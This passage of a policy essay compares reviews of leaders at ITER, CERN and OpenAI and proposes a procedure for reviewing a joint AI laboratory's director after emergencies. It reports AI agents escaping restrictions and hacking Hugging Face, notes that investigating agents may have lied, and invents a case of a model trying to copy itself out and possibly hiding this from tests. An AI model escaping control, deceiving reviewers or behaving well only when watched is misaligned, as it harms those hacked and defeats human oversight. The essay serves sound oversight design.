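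CERN's managers largely accepted the diagnosis. According to an article in CERN Courier that gave their side, the overrun was 18% of the cost of materials, about the same proportion as on CERN's previous big accelerator, but the new machine cost three times as much. The article admitted that CERN had not realized that a project of this size needed new controls at every level of the laboratory.

The Council accepted the committee's recommendations on the day it received the report and was pleased by how closely they matched Maiani's own plan. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the committee had delivered an interim report in March for CERN to use in its planning, which gave Maiani three months to adjust. Sharing the findings early was sensible if the Council wanted quick reform, but it made it harder for anyone judging the director-general to tell which ideas management would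 have had without the committee.

### What the CERN Council did with the report

The Council had also held back part of CERN's 2002 budget until the collider's funding became clearer, and it released the last 33 million francs of it at the June meeting. It backed the transfer of 500 million francs to the collider from other work. Maiani promised an action plan by September and a new financial framework by December. The management wrote the plan, which the library catalogue lists as CERN's *Action Plan and Timetable for the Implementation of the ERC's Recommendations* (2002).

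Much of the burden fell on people who had nothing to do with the overrun. CERN planned to shut two older accelerators for all of 2005, so physicists who relied on them would lose a year of experiments. Maiani conceded that the plan "under-uses the research potential" of the laboratory. The committee considered this necessary to finish the collider.

Maiani kept his post. The Council named a new director of finance at the same meeting, but the announcement did not link that appointment to the review. Maiani served until his term expired at the end of 2003, and Aymar, who had chaired the review, succeeded him.

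There is no evidence that Aymar wanted the job while he was running the committee, and knowing the laboratory's weaknesses was a good qualification for it. But a reviewer who might succeed the head has a reason to judge the head harshly, or to please the governments that will fill the vacancy. A council can easily remove this suspicion by asking reviewers to agree in advance not to take a senior post in the organization for a few years.

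### What carries over from a management crisis

The reviews at ITER and CERN concerned budget overruns, which are not emergencies. The reviewers judged years of management rather than a single decision, and nobody had to make the disputed decisions within hours. Neither case shows how to establish what a director knew at a particular moment or whether an alarm came too late.

The arrangements carry over because they don't depend on the kind of crisis. Both councils made the final decision on who led the review and received the findings directly. No WHO Director-General has faced this in the reviews of outbreaks. CERN's Council also tied the deadlines to its budget decisions, so the report arrived when governments had a decision to make.

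CERN's committee found that financial reporting was weak, and a laboratory that is slow to report financial problems may also be slow to report safety problems. An assessment every two years could reveal this before an emergency. But ITER's experience suggests that such assessments may have limited effect, since it had already received two critical ones before Madia's.

The member states had a strong reason to act on overspending because they paid for it from their own budgets. They might have less reason to act against a director who had stayed silent about a danger they preferred not to hear about.

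### The WilmerHale review of Sam Altman's removal

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. In a public statement, the board accused Altman of not being consistently candid with it. Four days later OpenAI decided to rehire both men, and most of the directors who had removed Altman left.

A Special Committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December to find out what had happened. According to OpenAI's published summary, the lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced the results on 8 March 2024.

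Altman had been back at work for more than two weeks when the lawyers started, so a finding against him would have required the new board to undo the decision that had just ended the crisis. The lawyers' clients were also directors of the company he ran. These circumstances made a detailed public account more important, though they don't mean that the lawyers softened their conclusions.

WilmerHale concluded that trust had broken down between Altman and the old board. It found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The lawyers criticized them for acting quickly and without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They also found that the board's statement had given its reasons accurately and that the board had acted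 within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

That last phrase means only that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal. It could still have been serious enough to make dismissal reasonable, so by the summary's wording a competent board could have removed him or kept him. The finding that the old board had described its reasons accurately shows what the directors believed, but not whether they were right about him.

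The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline. These reforms were useful, but outsiders did not know what had destroyed the old board's trust, so they could not tell whether the reforms addressed it.

### What OpenAI never published

OpenAI released only a summary of the review, without a list of witnesses or a chronology. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reported the conclusion about lost trust, but the summary did not describe the behaviour that led to it. Bret Taylor, the chair of the new board, called it "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

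OpenAI may have had no full report to release. *OODA Loop* wrote in March 2024 that WilmerHale had submitted one, but Tech Brew later reported, in an article on a *New Yorker* investigation, that the review had not produced a written report. In its summary, OpenAI said only that WilmerHale "briefed" the committee several times, which fits either account.

Accounts conflict over who received those briefings. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes the *New Yorker* as reporting that Altman believed all the directors who joined after his return had received them. An unnamed person the magazine quoted flatly denied this. The same article reported that many current and former employees were shocked by how little OpenAI had disclosed.

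Companies may understandably prefer spoken findings, because a written report could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. But without one, directors who join after the briefings have nothing to read, the person under review has no text to correct, and nobody can check whether the summary matches what the lawyers found. The IMF's evaluators had trouble reviewing the Greek loan because officials had not written things down, while at OpenAI the reviewers themselves seem to have left no full written account.

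Some of the missing detail became public anyway through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, over the company's turn away from its non-profit origins. Several people involved in Altman's removal gave evidence in 2026. Helen Toner, a former director, testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She described this as part of a pattern of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight.

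Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who removed Altman, said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the removal. Both accounts appear in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury also watched depositions by Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, who thought OpenAI had given safety less priority as its business grew, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk-OpenAI feud*.

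WilmerHale may still have reached the right conclusion. Toner and Sutskever had voted to remove Altman, so they had reason to defend the decision. The lawyers had interviewed members of the old board and may have heard the same stories but given them less weight. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman after less than two hours. But the verdict does not settle what Altman told his board, because the case was not about the 2023 dismissal and the defence had argued that Musk sued too late. Even so, the trial revealed far more about why the directors lost trust in Altman than the review OpenAI commissioned on that question.

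### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reviewed the incident itself, with oversight from its Safety and Security Committee, and hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its account, according to OpenAI (2026).

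OpenAI also asked for an independent analysis from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. The 91-page independent analysis and OpenAI's 37-page report both came out on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. On 29 July, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, all about which models were involved and how and why the agents behaved as they did. Six resembled questions in a template METR had already published. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

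The three investigators were supposed to spend two days at OpenAI. They asked about gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, which made six days in total. They saw more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000 for the analysis.

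The reviewers could not question the model responsible for about 95% of the activity because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data, just as the COVID-19 panel had to request documents from WHO.

### The limits the investigators stated

The most unusual limitation was the amount of material. Three people had six days to review more than a thousand very long records, so they used AI agents to do most of the reading. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had. They thought that people with enough time would have made fewer errors.

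OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It used this power to protect trade secrets, including some background on how the main model had been trained. Wijk and colleagues marked the important gaps and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. WHO's influenza and Ebola reviews included no comparable statement.

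The investigators also disclosed a conflict of interest that most reviewers do not mention. METR needs good relations with AI companies, and its staff worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. This concern affected some of their choices in drafting the report and negotiating what OpenAI could remove, though they stood by their conclusions. A permanent evaluator faces similar pressure, but companies can choose not to invite METR back.

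Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much OpenAI's control over the report mattered. One argued that it meant the report could not be called independent, and wanted companies to give investigators the access that US accident investigators get. Another thought the team was too small and the questions too narrow, and was reminded of the review of Altman. Others replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return when their data proved inadequate, and that the result was much better than having only the company's version. The critics are right about the terms of the investigation, though they knew them because the investigators published them.

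### Why nobody outside judged OpenAI's managers

The outside investigators did not judge management. Their agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repetition, as well as how the behaviour had arisen in training. In July METR had said that a full investigation should look for root causes and might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI got the quicker, narrower kind, which METR had accepted could still establish basic facts.

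The investigation also covered only 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from after 7 July. But the agents' unauthorized activity began in May and continued until OpenAI detected it on 19 July. The weeks before 7 July matter most for judging managers, because that is when somebody could have prevented the attack.

Most of what the public knows about those weeks comes from OpenAI. Its technical report showed that it had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had noticed some of the unauthorized activity in late May. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how far it went or what it meant. Wijk and colleagues record that OpenAI approved restarting the tests on 7 July.

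As with the Ebola warnings inside WHO, a reviewer would have to ask who read the team's observation in May, whom they told, who approved the restart, and what that person had asked about the earlier activity. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the process that led to its response. It deserves credit for publishing facts that embarrass it, but the outside investigators neither saw its report before publication nor checked its claims.

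OpenAI announced stricter isolation of its agents, more monitoring and delays to some training. These measures may well be right, but they came from the managers whose earlier decisions nobody outside the company had examined. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the outsiders' role as validating findings, advising on improvements and assessing the model's behaviour.

### Comparing the four reviews

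| | ITER, 2013 | CERN, 2002 | OpenAI, 2023–24 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved or hired the reviewers | The Council | The Council | A committee of the board | The company |
| Working time | Not found | Five months | Three months | Six days on site |
| Evidence | Not found | Interviews with managers and staff | Dozens of interviews, more than 30,000 documents | About 1,300 agent records, more than 70,000 messages and files, nine researchers |
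| Publication | None; summary leaked | Main findings announced the same day | The company's summary | Report of 91 pages, with passages removed |
| Judgement on management | New leadership needed | Serious weaknesses in financial control | Altman's conduct did not require removal | Outside the agreed questions |
| Consequence | New director-general after 16 months | New controls; director-general served out his term | Altman rejoined the board | New safeguards; no judgement on managers |

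Reviewers criticized management more plainly to the ITER and CERN councils than to OpenAI. This fits the idea that reviewers speak more freely when they answer to someone above the organization's head, but four cases are too few to prove it. The failures at ITER and CERN were also measurable in money and years, while OpenAI's lawyers had to assess a relationship.

The amount of evidence a review panel sees is a poor guide to what it will conclude. The investigators of 2026 saw more material than most panels do, but they could not say whether any manager had acted reasonably because nobody had asked them to assess that. CERN's committee worked mainly from consultations and interviews, and it identified the weak controls within five months.

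The more public reports were not followed by greater consequences either. The only change of director followed the least public of the four reports, and the longest published one led to no finding about any manager. But the ITER Council had the full assessment, while some of OpenAI's directors may not even have heard the briefings on Altman. A leak and an angry partner also pressed the Council to act.

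Altman's case also shows how a laboratory can depend on its director. WilmerHale found that the old board had not foreseen that dismissing him would destabilize the company, and he returned within days. The ITER Council chose a successor before Motojima left, which took more than a year but kept the project running.

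## A review procedure for the director of a joint AI laboratory

A joint AI laboratory was only a proposal in December 2026. The closest project was the European Future AI Initiative, which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched in Paris on 2 December. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reported that the seven states plan a non-profit laboratory owned by a consortium of governments. They expect to raise more than €1 billion for its first phase, partly as computing time and engineering help. They had not yet set up the consortium or the laboratory, or chosen a director, and work should start in the second quarter of 2027. An advisory committee will help choose the leadership, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. The founders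 therefore still have time to agree on how to review a director, which will be harder once they have a particular person in mind.

People often call a joint AI laboratory a "CERN for AI", but they mean different things by it. The policy researcher Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, means a single civilian project pooling the resources of many countries and companies, though he isn't sure this is the right plan. The European Commission has used the phrase for huge data centres, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*. The research institute RAND identified five competing versions in *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025).

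Some people who worry about AI oppose a joint laboratory. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a LessWrong post, argues that the versions that would do most for safety are unrealistic and that governments should first agree on a treaty with inspections. The head of an inspectorate might also need emergency powers, so a treaty would still leave the problem of reviewing how one person used them.

### What the proposals say about the director

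*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) describes a laboratory for the EU and close partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Its executive director would run it from day to day, have "overriding power" over the other directors and be able to dismiss them. A board of government representatives would appoint the executive director, receive quarterly reports and could replace him or her. One expert board would audit the laboratory's strategy and publish parts of its audits without interference from management. A second expert board would audit the safety rules. The laboratory would also agree in advance which developments in AI should lead to tighter oversight.

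Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, says more about emergencies, although she is writing about a US government project, not an international one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at all mental tasks.) She would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, the process that produces a model. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people. The project's board would decide whether to resume, after the technical team had presented evidence that resuming was safe.

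*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, proposes a project with nine founding countries. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and private companies would develop the AI under contract. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The proposal names no director and includes no review after an emergency.

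*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty meant to stop the development of superintelligence, contains the clearest emergency power for one person. Its Director-General could immediately change the limits on computing power and research if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it. The council could also recall the Director-General.

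### Starting the review automatically

These designs mostly check decisions before or as they are made. None of them includes the review procedure below, which combines arrangements that worked at WHO, the UN, the IMF, ITER, CERN and OpenAI with remedies for those that did not. Nobody has tried the whole combination.

The founding agreement should require a review whenever the director suspends a training run or outside access to the laboratory's models, so that no government can prevent one by voting against it. The founders cannot rely on the courts instead. CERN has immunity from legal process in its host countries, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), and a laboratory modelled on it would probably want the same protection. The review also shouldn't depend on a council vote on the emergency measure, because under the draft treaty's 30-day rule, a measure that lasted 21 days would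 end before the council had to consider it.

If only suspensions led to reviews, a director could avoid scrutiny by never raising the alarm. A review should therefore also start after a serious incident, or when the director rejects a formal safety warning or leaves it unanswered for a week. Such warnings could go through the channel Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, in which a three-person panel from outside the employee's chain of command considers the warning and a representative can present it to keep the employee anonymous.

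In October 2026, the UK government was considering a legal duty to report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). A laboratory with immunity might not have to obey such a law, so its founders would need to write a similar duty into their agreement.

To save time on harmless events, the chair of the reviewers could close a simple case within two weeks and publish a short explanation.

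### Having reviewers and evidence ready

Every three years, the governing council, which represents the member states, would agree on a list of about 20 possible reviewers. Each year it would name one of them as standby chair, so that someone could act on the first day of an emergency. When a review began, the council would have three days to appoint four more reviewers from the list. If it could not agree, the chair would draw the names by lot.

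Having governments agree a list of reviewers in advance avoids the dispute at WHO over reviewers whom the Director-General had appointed or helped to choose. It also makes it harder for governments to pick people for the verdict they want, because they would not yet know which decision was in dispute. But few people understand frontier AI well enough to serve, and many of those own shares in AI companies or hope to work for one. The council would have to check reviewers' interests every year and bar them from senior posts at the laboratory for some years afterwards, which would deter some good candidates.

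The expert boards in Petropoulos and colleagues' design should not carry out these reviews. One of these boards would help write the safety rules, share responsibility for daily compliance, and audit that compliance. It might well have advised the director on the disputed decision during the emergency. It could give the reviewers useful evidence, but if it joined them it would be judging its own work.

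The laboratory should routinely keep all training logs, test results, access records and work messages for at least 90 days. When a review starts, its systems should automatically stop all deletion and copy the records to an office that does not answer to the director. The IMF's evaluators waited more than a year for some documents about the Greek loan, and a training run can produce far more records than a loan. The copy should include the model, because the outside investigators at OpenAI could not question the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack after the company shut it down.

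Somebody could steal a possibly dangerous model that the office keeps, so the office would have to store it offline and let reviewers use it only in an isolated facility. Staff who know that the laboratory keeps their messages may also discuss sensitive matters by telephone instead. Requiring the director to write a short note after any call that affects an emergency decision would recover some of that information, though only the director's side.

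The reviewers will also need about ten technical staff who can search the records and repeat disputed tests. These people should already have security clearance, because getting it can take longer than the review. With enough staff, the reviewers would depend less on AI agents, which did most of the reading for the three investigators at OpenAI. If they use AI, they should choose a model that had no part in the incident.

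A standing team is expensive for an organization that may go years without an emergency, but the team could spend quiet periods running drills and checking that the record-keeping works. A government that dislikes a reviewer or an analyst can block that person by refusing a security clearance. Governments should have to raise these objections when the council agrees on the list, not after a review has begun.

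### Judging the decision and then the person

The founding agreement should require reviewers to treat needless alarms and late alarms as equally open to criticism. Reviewers would estimate the harm from both errors and ask whether a competent director could have made the same choice. They would ask this about the initial decision and about each later decision to continue. They would also publish the earliest and latest dates on which they would have defended an alarm. If they criticized only needless alarms, they might teach the next director to wait, as criticism over H1N1 may have done at WHO.

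This standard is harder to apply to AI than to influenza, because there have been few AI accidents from which to estimate the harm. Reviewers should show how much their verdict depends on those estimates, and say so if a reasonable change in one estimate would reverse the verdict.

The review would have two stages, as the UN's did after the Baghdad bombing, so that junior staff could speak freely in the first. The reviewers would report what the director did and whether it was reasonable, but would not recommend punishment. If they found signs of serious personal misconduct, such as hiding evidence or knowingly breaking a safety rule, the council would have to open a separate inquiry under different people, who would not see the reviewers' interview notes.

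The second inquiry may keep a director who has done nothing wrong under suspicion for several more months. The council could reduce that harm by setting a 90-day deadline.

### From the draft to the council's reply

Before publication, anyone the report criticizes would receive the relevant passages and the evidence for them, and have three weeks to answer. Some of that evidence will be secret, so the laboratory should offer to pay for a lawyer with security clearance.

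Every member state on the council would get the full report, although sharing it with more governments makes a leak more likely. A public version would appear on the same day, without details that could help somebody steal or misuse a model. The reviewers would draft this version, and the council could remove further passages only for reasons listed in the founding agreement. The reviewers would then state how many passages the council had removed and whether any affected the conclusions. This improves on the OpenAI investigation, in which the company decided what to take out.

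The council would have 60 days to accept or reject each recommendation in public and, for any action, to name the person responsible and give a date and a budget. Requiring a date would make it harder to do what Christine Lagarde did at the IMF, which was to support a recommendation without planning anything new. But governments that have to decide in 60 days may reject good proposals that they would have accepted after longer negotiations. They could be allowed one extension if they explained it publicly.

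### An invented case: a 21-day suspension

The following case, including every date and number in it, is invented.

On 3 March 2031, testers at a laboratory owned by nine states tell the director that its new model tried to copy itself to an outside computer in 6 of 200 test runs. The head of safety thinks the behaviour is real. The head of training thinks a badly written test instruction prompted it. The testers estimate a 10% chance that continuing would lead to a serious escape. The director suspends the training run and all outside access, including access to an older model that hospitals and universities use. The suspension costs €5 million a day.

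On 10 March, the testers repeat the test 400 times with the instruction corrected, and the model never tries to copy itself. They lower their estimate to 1%. The head of safety still worries that the model may have recognized the test and hidden its behaviour, a possibility that Hastings-Woodhouse also raises. The director orders a third test and keeps everything suspended until it finds no problems on 24 March. The 21-day suspension has cost €105 million.

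**Day 1, 3 March.** The standby chair confirms that the laboratory has stopped deleting records and sends the director four written questions:

- What do you know at this point, and who told you?
- Which smaller steps did you consider, and why did you reject them?
- What result would persuade you to end the suspension?
- When will you next decide whether to continue?

The director can answer these in under an hour. The chair interviews nobody and has no power to reverse the suspension. Written answers from the first day are valuable because the director and staff don't yet know how events will turn out.

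**Day 30, 1 April.** The suspension is over and the reviewers can interview people without disrupting the response. They ask when anyone first saw the model copy itself, and whether that person told the director. They ask why hospitals lost access to an older model that had not shown the behaviour, and whether anyone tested that model. They also ask what the third test could reveal that the second could not, and whether any government phoned the director between 10 and 24 March.

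The technical staff repeat the second test. If the model still had a 3% chance of trying to copy itself in each run, as the first test suggested, the chance of seeing no attempts in 400 independent runs would be about 1 in 200,000. So the corrected instruction almost certainly changed the model's behaviour. This does not show that the model is safe, because a model that recognized the test could have behaved well in all 400 runs.

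By **day 90, 31 May**, the reviewers have considered the replies to the critical passages they sent out on 1 May. They must now judge whether each decision was reasonable, what a different choice would have changed, and whether the council should open a separate inquiry.

The reviewers judge the first week of the suspension separately from the last two. The first week cost €35 million. With a 10% chance of an escape, it was worth the money if an escape would have done more than €350 million of damage (€35 million ÷ 0.10). The last two weeks cost €70 million and, with a 1% chance, were worth it only if the damage would have exceeded €7 billion (€70 million ÷ 0.01). Both thresholds are correct only if the escape would have happened in the period being judged and the suspension would have prevented it. The laboratory's own risk assessment, written in January, put the likely damage at between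 €1 billion and €5 billion, which is above the first threshold but below the second.

The reviewers conclude that the director was right to suspend training on 3 March, but they find the last two weeks of the suspension unjustified. According to the records, the third test used the same method as the second with more runs, so it could not have resolved the head of safety's objection. The reviewers also find that the director should have restored the hospitals' access as soon as the testers had checked the older model. They see no sign of misconduct and recommend no separate inquiry. The council has until 30 July to reply.

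By 10 March the director no longer had reason to believe the 10% estimate. The reviewers might have missed the error if they had judged all 21 days as one decision. A 10% chance of at least €1 billion in damage is an expected loss of €100 million or more, and avoiding that looks like a fair return on €105 million.

### How different evidence would change the verdict

Each row changes one fact in the invented case and leaves the others as they were.

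| Change in the evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The model tried to copy itself in 12 of the 400 repeated runs | The director was right to continue, and resuming on 10 March would have been a serious error |
| The third test used a new method that could catch a model hiding its behaviour | The last two weeks become easier to defend, because the test could have answered the remaining objection |
| A tester had sent the director the same warning on 10 February | The alarm came three weeks late, and the delay matters more than the length of the suspension |
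| The director knew about the faulty instruction on 3 March and hid it from the council | The suspension may still have been reasonable, but the council must open a separate inquiry |
| In June, outside researchers prove that the model could have escaped | No change, because nobody could have known this in March |

The last row would be the hardest to defend in public. Newspapers would report that the reviewers had criticized a director for being too careful with a model that turned out to be dangerous. The reviewers could answer that she had kept it suspended for a test that could not detect the danger.

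The calculation also stops being useful when the possible damage is extremely large. Suppose the January assessment had included a small chance of human extinction. Almost any suspicion would then justify an endless suspension, and reviewers could never fault a director for continuing one. In such cases they should look less at the calculation and more at whether the director was trying to find out if the suspicion was correct. A director who orders a test and says in advance which result would end the suspension has a much stronger defense than one who simply waits.

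### Harm that comes before any review

The most serious objection is that a review may come too late to matter. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses the possibility of an AI system improving itself far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. She calls this speculative but thinks that nobody has thoroughly refuted it. A report on day 90 would be useless in such a case, even if anyone survived to write it.

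The procedure does not resolve this objection. Only checks before or during the emergency could help, and the published designs include several. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the technical team would have to make a written safety case before each major stage of development, and a large majority of the board would have to approve it. Employees who wanted to halt a training run would go through one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. A report would have to follow within the hour. Forethought's shutdown switches would give governments a similar power.

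Such checks can be fast if people design and practise them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a US system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But letting many people stop the work makes needless stops more likely. She acknowledges that somebody could use safety as a cover for sabotage, and would limit the damage by requiring senior approval for a stop to continue beyond about an hour.

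A later review can still find out whether these checks worked in a smaller incident, which makes near misses especially worth reviewing. If a director takes a terrible risk, there may be no review if it goes wrong, and if it goes well, reviewers will find a laboratory running normally and a director who seems to have been right. They have to judge the risk the director took, even though it caused no harm.

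### Secrecy

Much of the evidence about a dangerous model will be dangerous to publish. A description of how the model got around its restrictions could help someone repeat the attack. Governments may also classify facts that are embarrassing but would not help an attacker.

The procedure partly answers this objection. Petropoulos and colleagues complain that public institutions often disclose too much about small matters and too little about important decisions. A review can do the reverse by publishing the dates, the options, the director's reasons and the verdict while leaving out the technical details. In the invented case, the review could disclose that the third test used the same method as the second without describing the test.

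Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewers on the technical questions. A second team with security clearance could check the main calculations, but the public would have to trust that team as well. The laboratory can best reduce this problem before an emergency, by publishing its general testing methods and the reasons for which it would end a suspension.

### Powerful members

A government that pays for most of the laboratory may protect a director who serves its interests, or try to remove one who does not. The proposed voting rules could allow this. Under Forethought's plan, most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing a model is among the listed exceptions that need broader support, but suspending a training run and appointing reviewers are not. Forethought accepts that the United States would run the project from day to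 day because it thinks the country would not join otherwise. The draft treaty would require consensus for council decisions, so either the United States or China could presumably block the recall of a Director-General.

The procedure answers part of this objection. A review would start without a vote, a chair would already be in place, and all members would see the full report. The council could also give each state one vote when appointing the other reviewers, as CERN's Council does for most decisions, even if it weighted other votes by financial contribution. A government that provided most of the money might refuse this, but it might agree more readily if the rule applied only to reviews and gave the reviewers no power over the laboratory.

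Physical control of the laboratory is a bigger problem than voting. Forethought's proposal would put half of the computing power in the United States, and a host government could refuse to let reviewers into a building. The laboratory should therefore keep a continuously updated copy of its records in another member state, protected so that neither host government can read it alone.

A review cannot force a council to act on its findings, so a government with a veto can keep a bad director in office despite a critical report. Publishing each state's vote and reasons would make this more embarrassing, but to prevent it, the founders would have to limit the veto before the first director takes office. A director targeted for removal would be somewhat better protected, because the founding agreement could require an independent finding of serious personal failure before any dismissal.

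### Fear of the review

A director who expects a review may delay raising an alarm to avoid criticism. The cost of a suspension is easy to see, at €105 million in the invented case, but an accident that was prevented leaves no damage to see. The director will also know that the member states lose money and research time every day a suspension lasts.

The procedure addresses much of this objection because ignoring a warning would lead to a review, just as raising the alarm would. Fear of a review might even make some directors suspend work whenever a warning arrives. Reviewers can discourage both reactions by praising sound decisions, including early alarms that turned out to be needless, as clearly as they criticize bad ones.

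Some directors will hesitate anyway, so the laboratory should not depend on one person to stop a dangerous training run. If junior staff can halt a run for an hour and a separate safety panel can extend the halt for a day, the director does not have to start every suspension. The director would still have to decide whether to resume the run, but with a day's more evidence and after it has already stopped.
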